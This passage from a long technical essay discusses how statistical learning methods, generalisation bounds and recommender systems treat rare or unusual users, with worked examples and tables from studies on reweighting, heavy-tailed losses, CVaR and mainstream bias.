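However, part of the difference may come from the scale. Suppose two viewers' answers vary around their true opinions with a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, and both viewers round to a whole number from 1 to 5. A viewer whose true opinion is 3 gives the same rating twice about 37% of the time. A viewer whose true opinion is 5.5, beyond the end of the scale, does so about 86% of the time, because most of their answers round to five stars. A repeated five-star rating is therefore good evidence that someone likes a film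 very much, but not of how far their opinion lies beyond five stars.

The patent application also proposes cleaning ratings by asking users to rate films again. If the two ratings differ greatly, the service deletes the original, and if they differ slightly, it keeps the one nearer the middle of the scale. Cleaning extreme ratings improved predictions more than cleaning mild ones, perhaps because extreme ratings have more effect on recommendations. But because the rule keeps the milder of two similar ratings, the service records strong opinions less often. The viewer with a true opinion of 5.5 gives a rating below five about 8% of the time, but with two ratings and this rule, the service fails to record a five about 15% of the time.

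Other choices are much less stable. Sifar and Srivastava, in *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, asked 58 people to choose between safer and riskier gambles, and repeated 30 of the problems one or two weeks later. The share of people choosing the riskier option was similar each time, with a correlation of 0.85 across problems. Individuals were far less consistent, with a median kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For someone who chooses each option half the time, this means giving the same answer about 66% of the time. The two gambles in each problem had matching expected values, so many participants may have had no strong preference. The study still shows that we can infer little about how predictable individuals are from a stable group average.

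### Records that agree with one another

When nobody has answered twice, agreement between different records may help. Random errors are usually scattered, while members of a minority tend to depart from the majority in similar ways. Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, use this difference. A record's gradient describes how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that record better. For logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no label from a list of features x, the gradient is

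(predicted probability - actual label) × (x, 1).

The first factor is close to zero for records that the model already fits, so their gradients are close to the origin. Badly fitted records keep their positions almost unchanged. A clustering algorithm can then treat a dense group of these badly fitted records as a minority and isolated ones as outliers.

Zeng and colleagues tested this on bird photographs in which some species appeared against unusual backgrounds. They scored how well clustering recovered the true groups, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. The best score was 0.39 using image features and 0.75 using gradients.

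*Alpha and Prejudice* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2024) sets weights directly from gradients. A record gains weight if fitting it would also improve the fit to the records with the highest losses, so a record whose gradient is unlike the others' gets little weight.

Both methods assume that errors don't agree with one another, which the contamination model does not assume. A script can produce thousands of false records that agree perfectly, and they would look like a minority. A more serious problem here is that a rare person may resemble no one else in the data. Clustering can keep a small group from being mistaken for noise, but it can't distinguish such a person from an isolated error unless several of their own records agree.

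### Knowing who belongs to a group

Information from outside the records can also break the tie. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) assumes that the developer knows who belongs to each group. Its method limits how much bad data can change a group's average prediction, and the limit is tighter when less of the bad data is in that group. Fraud among other users therefore can't change a minority group's average prediction by much.

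The guarantee is weak for small groups because it multiplies the change in a group's average prediction by the group's share before limiting it, and the limit includes a small allowance. If that allowance is 0.01 and the group's share is 1%, the average prediction could move from 0 to 1 without breaking the guarantee. The guarantee also does not identify which records within the group are wrong.

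Knowing only the size of a minority is even less useful. Li and colleagues suggest estimating it without recording anyone's membership. Each person tosses a coin. If it lands tails, they answer truthfully, and if it lands heads, they toss again and answer according to the result. If a share b of people answer yes, the minority's share is about 2b - 1/2. For a minority of 1%, a survey of 10,000 people gives a standard error of about one percentage point, as large as the minority itself. Even an exact figure would help only to set α, and would not show whether a particular high-loss record came from a member of the minority or from an error.

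### Discounting disagreement with the majority

Oh and colleagues use the majority's preferences to judge which of a minority's comparisons to trust. They start with a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data, and adapt it to raters from one country. When the global model agrees with a rater's choice, the comparison keeps its full weight. When it scores the rejected response higher by an amount d, the weight is

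e^(-d/β),

where β is a setting close to 1. Their reasoning is that small disagreements probably reflect real cultural differences, while large ones are more likely to be mistakes. Among the most divergent responses in their data were one with computer code pasted into it and another that was a rambling, crudely worded family anecdote.

The weight depends only on the global model's scores, even though the raters also scored each response on a scale up to 100. The table applies the formula with β = 1 to four of Oh and colleagues' examples.

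| Question and rater's country | Rater's scores for the chosen and rejected responses | d | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Am I too old to learn Japanese? (Canada) | 31, 11 | 6.25 | 0.002 |
| Was Nietzsche wrong? (Canada) | 92, 52 | 1.40 | 0.25 |
| How many countries use the death penalty? (South Africa) | 85, 30 | 1.08 | 0.34 |
| Why should I not cheat in my exams? (Chile) | 94, 93 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

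The near-tie about exams gets twice the weight of the clear preference about Nietzsche. In the Japanese example, the rater chose a direct answer over one that begins as if the chatbot were a 58-year-old hoping to learn a language. The global model seems wrong there, yet the formula gives the rater's comparison almost no weight.

The full method also filters out most of the comparisons on which the global model already agrees with the rater. Oh and colleagues tested each part of the method on raters from seven countries.

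| Training | Accuracy on all comparisons | Accuracy where raters disagree with the global model |
|---|---|---|
| All comparisons, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Discount only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Filter and discount | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and discount, tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The discount alone made the model worse at predicting the preferences that set these raters apart. Adding the filter more than made up for this, but tuning then lowered accuracy on those preferences by 12 points while raising overall accuracy by less than one point. Oh and colleagues do not think higher accuracy in the last column is always better, because some of those comparisons are errors or reflect views they do not want a model to adopt. But the column does not separate such cases from sincere preferences.

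The discount treats sincere extreme views more harshly than Huber's estimator does. Huber's estimator limits the influence of a distant record, while the discount shrinks that influence towards zero as the disagreement grows. At d = 3, about 20 sincere raters who disagree with the global model have as much influence as one who agrees with it. Preventing a single comparison from dominating is not a good reason for the discount, because the usual training loss already prevents this. However badly a model fits a comparison, the loss changes by at most one unit for each unit of change in the difference between the two scores.

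Reducing the weight of raters who change their choice when asked the same question again would target errors more directly. A rater who prefers the same unpopular response both times would keep full weight. This method would require asking some questions twice, and it would still need a separate check for scripts and for raters who misunderstand the task.

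## Does a guarantee about the average cover a rare person?

Theorems support all four methods (limiting, borrowing, storing and reweighting), but most of these theorems concern a model's average loss on new data. A rare person contributes very little to that average, so a theorem can guarantee a low average loss and still allow almost any loss for that person.

### What a generalisation bound is

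A model's risk is its average loss over the whole population. Developers cannot compute it, because most of the population is missing from their data, so they compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on the records they have. A generalisation bound limits the gap between the two. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives a simple one for a developer who chooses among M models using n independent records, when every loss lies between 0 and C. With probability at least 1 - δ, all M models satisfy

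risk ≤ empirical risk + C√(log(M/δ)/(2n)).

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For any one model, the probability that the risk exceeds the empirical risk by more than s is at most e^(-2ns²/C²). Adding up this limit over all M models, setting the total equal to δ and solving for s gives the bound. The bound has to cover every model because the developer chooses one after seeing the data, and may choose one whose empirical risk is low only by chance.

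With 1,000 models, 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.022C. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer a loss of 0, a model with a measured error rate of 10% has a true error rate of at most 12.2%. If losses can reach 100, the term is 2.2, and if losses have no upper limit, the bound is infinite.

The range matters because large losses can fall on people whom the sample missed. A loss of one million on one person in a million adds 1 to the risk, but 99% of samples of 10,000 people include no such person. Brownlees, Joly and Lugosi (2015) wrote in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Heavy-Tailed Losses* that essentially all of the theory assumed either bounded losses or tails about as light as a normal distribution's. Bounded losses are still a common assumption, for example in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2026).

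The probability δ limits the chance of drawing a data set for which the bound fails. A bound with 99.9% confidence fails for at most one data set in a thousand, but the model may still fail for more than one person in a thousand.

Many theorems instead bound the excess risk, which is a model's risk minus the risk of the best available model. If every model's empirical risk is within s of its true risk, the model with the lowest empirical risk has an excess risk of at most 2s.

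### Heavy-tailed losses with finite variance

Brownlees and colleagues replace the empirical risk with Catoni's estimate, which compresses large losses, and choose the model with the lowest estimate. If the variance of every model's loss is at most v, all M estimates are within about

√(2v log(M/δ)/n)

of the true risks, with probability at least 1 - 2δ. The standard deviation √v thus replaces the range C. In the example population where 1% of people have a loss of 100 and the rest have none, v is 99. With 1,000 models and 10,000 records, the gap at 95% confidence is about 0.46, compared with 2.2 from the bound that uses the range. It would stay at 0.46 if losses could be far larger than 100, provided that the variance stayed the same.

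This follows directly from Catoni's earlier work. But most models have continuous parameters, so a developer chooses from infinitely many models, and log M is infinite. Brownlees and colleagues solved this with chaining, which approximates the set of models by finer and finer finite grids and adds up the errors between one grid and the next. The developer still has to know v in advance. One of their two main theorems also requires a limit on how much any two models' losses can differ on the same record.

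Hsu and Sabato's method does not require a known variance. It splits the data into groups, trains a separate model on each, and selects one that is close to more than half of the models. If each group has a clearly better than even chance of producing a good model, most of the models are probably good, and so is the selected one. For linear regression with d features, the excess risk is at most of the order of d log(1/δ)/n times the lowest achievable risk. This result requires slightly more than four finite moments for the features, but only a finite variance for the noise. Earlier results of this strength needed bounded data, light tails or a procedure that required heavy computation.

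Lugosi and Mendelson (2016), in *Risk minimization by median-of-means tournaments*, compare models in pairs. They split the records into blocks, and the model with the lower average loss in more than half of the blocks wins. The procedure selects a model that beats every rival clearly different from it. An extreme record affects only one block, so it can seldom change which model wins.

In Lugosi and Mendelson's linear regression example, with d features, n data points and noise of standard deviation σ, the smallest achievable error in the coefficients is of the order of σ√(d/n). When the data are heavy-tailed, ordinary least squares can guarantee this accuracy only with some fixed probability. Their tournament fails to reach it with probability at most 2e^(-cd), where c is a constant, so failure is extremely unlikely when there are many features. They write that, apart from a few special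 cases, no earlier method had come close to the best possible combination of accuracy and confidence.

### Heavy-tailed losses with infinite variance

If only moments up to order q are finite, for some q between 1 and 2, the error typically shrinks as n^(-(1 - 1/q)), as in mean estimation, instead of n^(-1/2). For q = 1.5, the rate is n^(-1/3). Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky, in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance*, extend the method based on Catoni's estimate to q between 1 and 2. *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lp Correlation Vα* (2026) notes that if only the first moment is finite, no single power-of-n rate holds for every distribution.

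For linear regression, Tajdini, Scarlett and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance*, found a procedure that requires neither q nor the scale of the noise:

1. Make a rough first estimate by minimising the sum of absolute errors.
2. Compute each record's residual, the difference between its value and the current prediction.
3. Set the largest residuals to zero, using a threshold estimated from separate records.
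4. Fit these residuals with a regression method designed for finite variance, and add the result to the current estimate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh records, for about log n rounds.

If ν is an upper limit on the noise's moment of order q, the error is at most of the order of

ν^(1/q) × ((d + log(1/δ))/n)^(1 - 1/q).

Researchers could already estimate the coefficients one at a time, but that multiplied the error by √d. A better rate was known only for features with light tails. The new result by Tajdini and colleagues requires the features to have four finite moments, and they leave open whether a weaker condition would suffice. With q = 1.5 and 10,000 features, their result reduces the factor that depends on d from 100 to about 22. They also prove that, with enough records, no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. Their procedure is practical whenever the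 finite-variance method it uses is practical. They describe tournaments, by contrast, as computationally inefficient.

Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, keep the ordinary average and bound its error in one direction only. Since losses cannot be negative, only one tail is heavy. A single enormous loss can push the empirical risk far above the true risk, but nothing comparable can push it far below. With probability at least 1 - δ, every model satisfies

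risk ≤ empirical risk + 2R + B^(1/q) × (q log(1/δ)/((q - 1)n))^(1 - 1/q).

B is an upper limit on the qth moment of any model's loss. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models' losses can match random plus and minus signs. The bound is useful only if R is small, which a finite moment does not ensure.

Two other results from the same year came close to this one. *Stability analysis under Finite Lp Moments* (Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues, 2026) allows infinite variance, but in its bound the probability of a large error falls only as a power of the error's size. *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) proves a much faster, exponential decline for averages, but its bound covers only a finite number of models. Eshima and colleagues extend this bound to infinitely many.

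If the values in the earlier population, where one person in ten million has a value of 31,464, are one model's losses, then R is 0 and B is 99 for q = 2. With 10,000 records and 99.9% confidence, the true risk is at most 0.37 above the measured risk. This bound is one-sided. The rare sample that includes such a person greatly overstates the risk, so a developer with that sample might reject a good model for a worse one. The theorem therefore bounds the chosen model's risk but not its excess risk, which also depends on whether the sample overstated the best model's risk.

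### From the average to a small group

Suppose a theorem guarantees an average excess risk of at most r. Measure each person's excess against the best predictor for that person, so that nobody's excess is negative. A group that makes up a share p of people contributes p times its own average excess to the total. This contribution cannot be more than r, so

the group's average excess ≤ r/p.

With r = 0.01, the limit is 0.02 for half the population and 0.1 for a tenth. For a group that is 1% of the population, the limit is 1, which every model satisfies when losses lie between 0 and 1. No better limit is possible without more information, because a model that is perfect for 99% of people and always wrong for the rest has an average excess of exactly 0.01.

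The theorems above guarantee even less, because they concern excess risk relative to the best model in a given set, and that model may be wrong about a minority. Suppose 99% of people like a film, 1% dislike it, and the available models have no information that separates the two groups. Predicting that everyone likes the film gives the lowest risk, so its excess risk is zero, even though it is wrong about everyone in the 1%.

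### Bounds on the worst-served share

A developer can avoid the step from r to r/p by bounding the loss of the worst-served people directly. The usual measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss among the worst-served share p. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) studies models trained to minimise CVaR when the losses have only a finite moment of order q. Previous guarantees mostly required bounded losses, light tails or finite variance.

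Their method caps losses at a level that rises with n. The excess CVaR of the trained model is then at most

(1/p) × (4R + cB^(1/q) × n^(-(1 - 1/q))),

where c depends on q and δ. They also prove a lower bound that depends on p, B and n in the same way.

The factor 1/p seems to make this as weak as r/p. However, B is small when only a few people have large losses. If losses outside the worst share are negligible and the average of loss^q inside it is b, then B = pb. The second term becomes

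cb^(1/q) × (pn)^(-(1 - 1/q)).

The accuracy therefore depends on pn, the expected number of records from the worst-served share. With n = 10,000 records and p = 1%, the guarantee is about as precise as an average over 100 records.

The next table shows how much more data a developer needs to make a guarantee about a 1% group as tight as the existing guarantee about the average. It leaves out the complexity term R and assumes that losses within the group have a similar scale.

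| Method | Finite variance | Finite moment of order 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound the average, then divide by p | 10,000 times as much | 1,000,000 times as much |
| Bound the worst-served share directly | 100 times as much | 100 times as much |

Contamination also limits the direct method. If a share ε of the records is corrupt, Mulumudi and colleagues' bound for a robust version of the method gains an extra term. Under the same simplification, this term is on the order of (ε/p)^(1 - 1/q) times the scale of the group's losses, so when ε is close to p, it is about as large as the losses. This agrees with the earlier argument that errors can look exactly like a minority of the same size.

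Mulumudi and colleagues also construct a case in which changing one record reverses which of two models has the lower measured CVaR. The ranking by average loss reverses too, because at least a fraction 1 - p of the losses in their example are zero, which makes CVaR equal to the average loss divided by p. The example therefore shows that heavy tails can make the choice of model unstable under either objective, although Mulumudi and colleagues describe the instability as a difference from minimising the average loss.

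### Records are not people

All the bounds above treat the n records as independent, but records from the same person usually resemble one another. Suppose a service has 990 users with 10 records each and 10 users with 10,000 each. The ten heavy users hold 91% of the 109,900 records.

In the extreme case, a model has the same loss on all of a user's records. The average over records is then a weighted average of 1,000 users' losses, in which a user with n records has a weight proportional to n. If users are independent and their losses have equal variance, this average is as noisy as a simple average over

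(sum of n)² / (sum of n²)

users. This is the effective number of users. Here it is 109,900² divided by 1,000,099,000, or about 12.

Hoeffding's inequality also holds for weighted averages if we replace n with the effective number. The table gives the resulting gap between measured and true risk at 95% confidence, for 1,000 candidate models with losses between 0 and 1.

| Calculation | Number used for n | Gap |
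|---|---|---|
| Treat every record as independent | 109,900 | 0.007 |
| Weight users by their records | 12 | 0.64 |
| Weight users equally | 1,000 | 0.07 |

A developer who used the first row would claim a guarantee almost a hundred times tighter than the data support.

In practice, losses also vary within each user's records. Let N be the total number of records and ρ the correlation between the losses on two records from the same user. The data are then worth

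N / (1 + ρ((sum of n²)/N - 1))

independent records. Even with ρ = 0.1, the 109,900 records are worth only about 121.

Large real datasets can have the same problem. If the reported spread in conversations per WildChat user is a standard deviation, the effective number of users is about 140, out of 2.64 million. Removing a few automated accounts would probably raise the effective number a great deal.

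If records per user follow a power law with a tail index a between 1 and 2, the effective number for U users is of the order of U^(2 - 2/a). For a million users, that is about 10,000 with an index of 1.5 and about 100 with an index of 1.2, which was roughly the index for token use at Cursor. Recruiting more users therefore tightens the guarantee slowly, because larger samples also bring in users with even more records.

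### Giving each user equal weight

A developer can instead average each user's losses and then average across users. In the example, each user then has a thousandth of the total weight, and the bound uses n = 1,000. A record from a heavy user counts a thousandth as much as one from a light user.

Averaging over people instead of records gives a guarantee about a typical person rather than a typical answer. A developer who wants to know how many bad answers the service gives should still average over records. If the model performs differently for heavy and light users, the two averages will differ no matter how much data the developer collects.

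Ten records are too few to measure one user's loss precisely, but the measurement errors largely cancel in an average over 1,000 users. They do not cancel when the developer looks for the worst-served users. Suppose the model's true error rate is 20% for every user. With ten test records each, the 1% of users with the highest measured error rates would average about 57% by chance alone. CVaR calculated from these rates would make the model appear to serve a minority badly, even though its true error rate is the same for everyone.

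A real minority would also be hard to measure. If it made up one per cent of 1,000 users, it would contain ten people, so a guarantee about it would depend on about ten independent observations, even if each person had thousands of records. More records per person make it easier to tell who is badly served, but we need data from more people to learn how badly the model would serve others like them.

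### A person with few records

The most direct evidence of a model's accuracy for a named person is a test on that person's own answers. If the model predicts ten out of ten correctly, its true error rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. After 1,000 correct predictions in a row, that limit falls to 0.3%. These figures assume that the test questions are a random sample of the questions the model will be used on later. Data about other people can lower these limits only with some assumption about how those people resemble this one.

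To prove that no method can beat their rate, Tajdini and colleagues consider data in which each record concerns one of d coefficients, picked at random. If each coefficient represents a person's average preference, the n records cover d people, with about n/d records each.

When this comes to ten records per person, a person's response is zero on 39 occasions out of 40 and 40 times their average value on the other, which may be positive or negative. About 78% of people have only zero responses in the data, so their records would look the same whether their preference was positive or negative. The signs are independent across people, so other people's responses don't help, and every method has to guess the sign for these people.

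The lower bound on the error depends on n/d, the number of records per person, so adding another million people with ten records each does not reduce it. The construction is a worst case, and most real preferences show up more often than once in 40 occasions. But some extreme preferences resemble it, such as a severe nut allergy, which matters only when a recipe contains nuts.

Shrinkage and matrix factorisation can do better than this because they assume that people's tastes are related. A developer can test the assumption on users with long histories by hiding all but ten of each person's records and predicting the rest. This test shows how well these methods work for those users, including any rare people among them. To apply the result to a rare person who has only ten records, the developer must assume that rare people with short histories resemble others as much as rare people with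 long histories do.

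## Do recommender systems serve unusual users worse?

Researchers have to measure how well a model serves unusual people because no theorem settles it. They hide some of each user's choices, have a recommender predict them, and compare its accuracy for typical and unusual users. The predictions are usually more accurate for typical users, a difference researchers call mainstream bias. The size of the gap, and occasionally its direction, depends on how a study defines "unusual".

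### How NDCG scores a list

The most common score in these studies is normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. The recommender ranks the items that are not in the user's training records. A hidden item at position i earns 1/log2(i + 1) points, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.23 for twentieth. NDCG@20 is the total for the first 20 places divided by the highest total possible for that user. If a viewer has three hidden films and only two appear in the first 20 places, at second and ninth, the score is (0.63 + 0.30)/(1 + 0.63 + 0.5), or about 0.44.

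A low score can mean that the recommender has learned little about a user or that the user's choices are hard to predict. Suppose one viewer's next film is equally likely to be any of ten and another's is equally likely to be any of a hundred. A recommender that knew both sets exactly, tested on one hidden film per viewer, would average 0.45 for the first and 0.07 for the second. The first score is more than six times the second, even though neither viewer has any excess risk, because no recommender could do better.

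### Three ways to identify unusual users

The first method compares each user with everyone else. In *Countering Mainstream Bias via End-to-End Adaptive Local Learning*, Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2024) use Jaccard similarity, the number of items two users both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. They average each user's similarity to all other users, then sort users into fifths from least to most typical.

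This average depends on how many films a person has rated as well as on taste. In MovieLens-1M, a public collection of film ratings, the average user has rated about 165 films. Someone who has rated 20 films can have a similarity of at most 20/165, or 0.12, with a user who has rated 165, even if that user has rated all 20. Two users who have each rated 165 films, with only 60 in common, have a similarity of 0.22. The least typical fifth is therefore likely to include people with common tastes who have rated few films.

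Average similarity can also make members of a close-knit minority look isolated. A user with a similarity of 0.5 to 59 people and 0.05 to the other 5,980 has an average of 0.054. A user with a similarity of 0.1 to everybody has an average of 0.1 and looks more typical, although only the first has close neighbours to base recommendations on.

The second method is to classify users by the popularity of the items they choose. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (Liu, Weis and colleagues, 2026) calls users "niche" if the average popularity of their items is below the median. This identifies people who like tail items, so an unusual person who watches only popular titles would count as mainstream.

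The third method identifies unusual users by the recommender's accuracy. Li (2023), in *Metric Optimization and Mainstream Bias Mitigation in Recommender Systems*, trains an ordinary model and treats people as unusual if it predicts their hidden validation choices poorly. This finds the people whom the model serves badly, but it cannot distinguish rare tastes from short histories or erratic choices. It also makes mainstream bias true by definition, since poor service is what marks a user as unusual. The accuracy scores are noisy, and Li recommends at least four hidden choices per user.

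Methods for identifying unusual users often disagree. Li compared four measures of typicality on MovieLens-1M, all of which ignore the recommender's accuracy. Two placed few people at either extreme, while the other two gave heavily skewed scores, in opposite directions. The same person could therefore be typical by one measure and unusual by another. Li also found that groups based on validation accuracy accounted for about twice as much of the variation in test scores as groups based on average similarity, so similarity to other people is a fairly weak guide to who gets poor recommendations.

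### The gap in recommendation quality

Pan and colleagues measured the gap for MultVAE, a widely used neural network that compresses a user's choices into a short vector and uses that vector to score every item. The table gives MultVAE's NDCG@20 on three data sets.

| Users, by average similarity to others | MovieLens-1M | Yelp reviews | Amazon CDs and vinyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least typical fifth | 0.235 | 0.069 | 0.110 |
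| Second fifth | 0.276 | 0.071 | 0.132 |
| Middle fifth | 0.299 | 0.073 | 0.137 |
| Fourth fifth | 0.365 | 0.090 | 0.146 |
| Most typical fifth | 0.455 | 0.136 | 0.160 |

On MovieLens-1M and Yelp, recommendations for the most typical users score nearly twice as high as those for the least typical, but most of that difference is between the middle and the most typical users. On Yelp, the least typical fifth scores almost the same as the middle fifth, so the difference there is mainly that the most typical users get unusually good recommendations. The least typical fifth stands out from the rest only on the Amazon data.

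History length probably accounts for some of the gap, because it affects the score as well as the grouping. Pan and colleagues hid a fifth of each user's choices for the test, which is about 33 films for someone with 165 ratings and four for someone with 20. A random list would score about three times as high for the first person because more films count as correct. Random lists score below 0.01 in both cases, so chance alone explains little of the gap, but a list of popular films would also score higher for the person with more hidden films. Comparing users with equally long histories would show how much of the gap comes from taste.

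Accuracy also takes longer to peak for the least typical users. On MovieLens-1M, it peaked near 300 epochs, or passes through the training data, compared with about 60 for the most typical users. A developer who stops training when accuracy peaks for the most typical users therefore stops too early for the least typical.

The gap can disappear or reverse when users are grouped by how popular their items are. Liu and colleagues tested LightGCN, a recommender that learns from the network of links between users and items. They measured recall@20, the share of a user's hidden items that appear in the top 20 recommendations. Their niche group is half of all users, so the recall for the mainstream half can be calculated from the niche and overall figures.

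| Data | Niche half | Mainstream half |
|---|---|---|
| Gowalla (visits to places) | 20.1% | 16.0% |
| Yelp (reviews of businesses) | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| Amazon (reviews of books) | 3.2% | 3.8% |

On Gowalla, people who visited less popular places got better recommendations, so a preference for unpopular items does not by itself make someone hard to serve. These people may be easier to predict because someone who mostly visits places in a small town has few options nearby.

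### Different kinds of unusual listener

In *Support the underground*, Kowald, Muellner and colleagues (2021) studied users of Last.fm, a service that records what people listen to. They measured how mainstream each user was by how closely the user's most-played ranking of artists matched the ranking for all users. They excluded very light and very heavy listeners, partly because the heaviest accounts were often radio stations. They then compared the 2,074 least mainstream of the remaining listeners with 2,074 others chosen at random.

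The recommender predicted how often each person played a track, on a scale from 1 for the person's least-played track to 1,000 for their most-played. The most accurate of four methods, a form of matrix factorisation, had an average error of 57.8 for unusual listeners and 54.8 for mainstream ones. The other three also had larger errors for unusual listeners.

Kowald and colleagues then grouped the unusual listeners by the sound of their music and named each group after its leading genre.

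| Group | Listeners | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Hard rock | 919 | 59.7 |
| Folk | 369 | 57.2 |
| Electronica | 642 | 56.6 |
| Ambient | 143 | 54.2 |
| Mainstream listeners | 2,074 | 54.8 |

The gap in error between hard-rock and ambient listeners was nearly twice the gap between unusual and mainstream listeners. Ambient listeners were the smallest group but had about the same error as mainstream listeners. They played similar genres to one another and also listened to music favoured by other groups. The hard-rock group was less uniform, including fans of both hard rock and hip-hop, and its members listened less to other groups' music. This pattern fits the case for borrowing information, but four groups are weak evidence for a general rule.

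Unusual listeners made up half of the data in this experiment, but about 16% of the pool Kowald and colleagues selected them from. The gap therefore cannot be due simply to mainstream listeners outnumbering them, and it might be larger on a real service.

### Giving unusual users more weight

A simple fix is to give unusual users more weight in training, as in the proposal to favour the worst-served. Li tested two ways of assigning the same set of weights to users in four data sets. One gave the most weight to people with low average similarity to others, and the other to people with low validation accuracy. At the strongest setting, the most unusual user had 80 times the weight of the most typical.

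The next table shows how NDCG changed relative to ordinary training. The worst-served fifth are the people with the lowest test scores under the ordinary model.

| Data | Similarity weights, worst-served fifth | Accuracy weights, worst-served fifth | Accuracy weights, least similar fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | -0.7% | +3.9% | +3.1% |
| BeerAdvocate (beer reviews) | -2.6% | +3.0% | -2.9% |
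| Amazon digital music | +3.7% | +5.5% | +0.2% |
| Amazon musical instruments | +3.4% | +4.5% | +0.2% |

Similarity weights made recommendations worse for the worst-served fifth on two of the four data sets. The least similar fifth, whom the weights favoured, lost 1.8% on MovieLens-1M and 5.3% on BeerAdvocate, and gained at most 0.2% on the Amazon data. A larger weight makes the model fit a person's known choices more closely, but this doesn't help much if those choices are poor predictors of the hidden ones.

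Accuracy weights helped the worst-served fifth of users on all four data sets. But for the least similar fifth, they brought almost no gain on the Amazon data and made results worse on BeerAdvocate. Whether the weights help unusual users therefore depends on whether "unusual" means worst served or least similar.

Some of the gain for the worst-served fifth may also come from chance. People served badly in one training run tend to be served better in the next, even if the developer changes nothing. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic (2021), in *Leave No User Behind*, show this by training the same matrix-factorisation model twice and comparing each person's errors. A fair test of reweighting would subtract the improvement that retraining alone produces.

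### Local models and mixtures of experts

Reweighting still fits one model to everybody, whereas local methods give people different models, each trained mainly on data from similar users. In one version, a developer trains a model on all the data and then adjusts a separate copy for each person, using the records of similar users. On MovieLens-1M, this produces 6,040 models, one per user. Another version needs less computation because it trains only 100 models around selected users and combines their predictions for everyone else.

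Pan and colleagues replace these hand-made neighbourhoods with a mixture of 100 "experts", each a small MultVAE network. The mixture works as follows:

1. Every expert predicts the user's choices.
2. The system measures each expert's loss on validation choices that it has hidden from that user's training records.
3. It gives each expert a weight proportional to e^(1/loss) and averages the predictions.
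4. After an initial period of ordinary training, it gives more weight to users whose loss is still falling quickly.

If two experts have losses of 0.5 and 1, the better one gets 73% of the weight. If their losses are 5 and 10, it gets only about 52%, so the weights depend on the scale of the losses as well as the ranking of the experts.

The table shows changes in NDCG@20 compared with a single standard model. The first figure in each cell is for the least typical fifth of users, and the second is for the most typical fifth.

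| Repair | MovieLens-1M | Yelp reviews | Amazon CDs and vinyl |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight for unusual users | +4%, 0% | +2%, -2% | +3%, -4% |
| One local model per user | +15%, +2% | +8%, +6% | +22%, +11% |
| Mixture of experts | +17%, +4% | +13%, +11% | +27%, +26% |

Local models and the mixture both did much better than reweighting. On MovieLens-1M, the mixture raised the score for the least typical fifth of users to 0.275, and scores for every other fifth rose too. Separate models largely avoid the trade-off between unusual and typical users that arises when both groups share one model's parameters.

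The system's size doesn't fully explain the gain. Pan and colleagues also tested a mixture in which a small neural network learned how to weight the experts, but it raised the least typical fifth's score only to 0.251 and slightly lowered the overall average. Weighting experts by their loss raised the score to 0.271. Some of that advantage may come from using more information about each person, because this method uses each person's validation choices to select experts, while the standard model doesn't use those choices to make predictions.

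Adjusting the users' weights during training added only 0.003 for the least typical fifth of users and 0.014 for the most typical fifth. Differences in learning speed therefore explained little of the gap that remained after the experts were added.

The mixture improved accuracy for everyone, so it hardly made the service more equal. The accuracy gap between the most and least typical fifths of users fell from 0.219 to 0.199 on MovieLens-1M, but grew from 0.067 to 0.073 on Yelp and from 0.050 to 0.062 on the Amazon data. The mixture met Pan and colleagues' aim of helping the least typical users without harming others, but a developer who wanted equal accuracy would judge it a failure on two of the three data sets.

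### Niche users who are also heavy users

Liu and colleagues found that many unusual users leave a lot of records, so a shortage of data may not explain why these users would get worse recommendations. The researchers split users at the median by activity and, separately, by the popularity of their choices. Users who were both niche and highly active made up 23% to 26% of all users but accounted for 38% to 45% of the interactions.

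Active niche users were also more common than chance would predict. Liu and colleagues compared the real data with shuffled versions, in which they repeatedly swapped items between users while keeping every user's activity and every item's popularity unchanged. In all three data sets, the number of active niche users was more than two standard deviations above the average for the shuffled data. The earlier data from Netflix and Yahoo are consistent with this result.

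Liu and colleagues tested whose records were most useful by training a model on a random fifth of users, adding users of one kind, and measuring how much recommendations improved for the original fifth. Adding active niche users produced the largest overall improvement on all three data sets. It also raised recall for niche users by up to 10%, the best result on two data sets and the second best on the third.

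Active users contribute more records per person, so they have an advantage over light users in this test. Comparing active niche users with active mainstream users is fairer, but the niche users still had 3% to 19% more records each. Even so, the result is a reason not to routinely delete the heaviest users as outliers. Some are scripts or radio stations, but others supply much of what a recommender can learn about less popular items.

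Liu and colleagues then gave more weight to active users and to less popular items. With simple matrix factorisation, niche users' recall rose by 23% on average. With LightGCN, which was already far more accurate, it rose by about 4% on Yelp and hardly changed on the other two data sets. A change that greatly improves a weak recommender may therefore add little to a stronger one. Niche users also include both active and light users. Because the method gives light users less weight, niche recall could rise even if recommendations got worse for people with rare tastes and short histories.

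### Language models and recent recommenders

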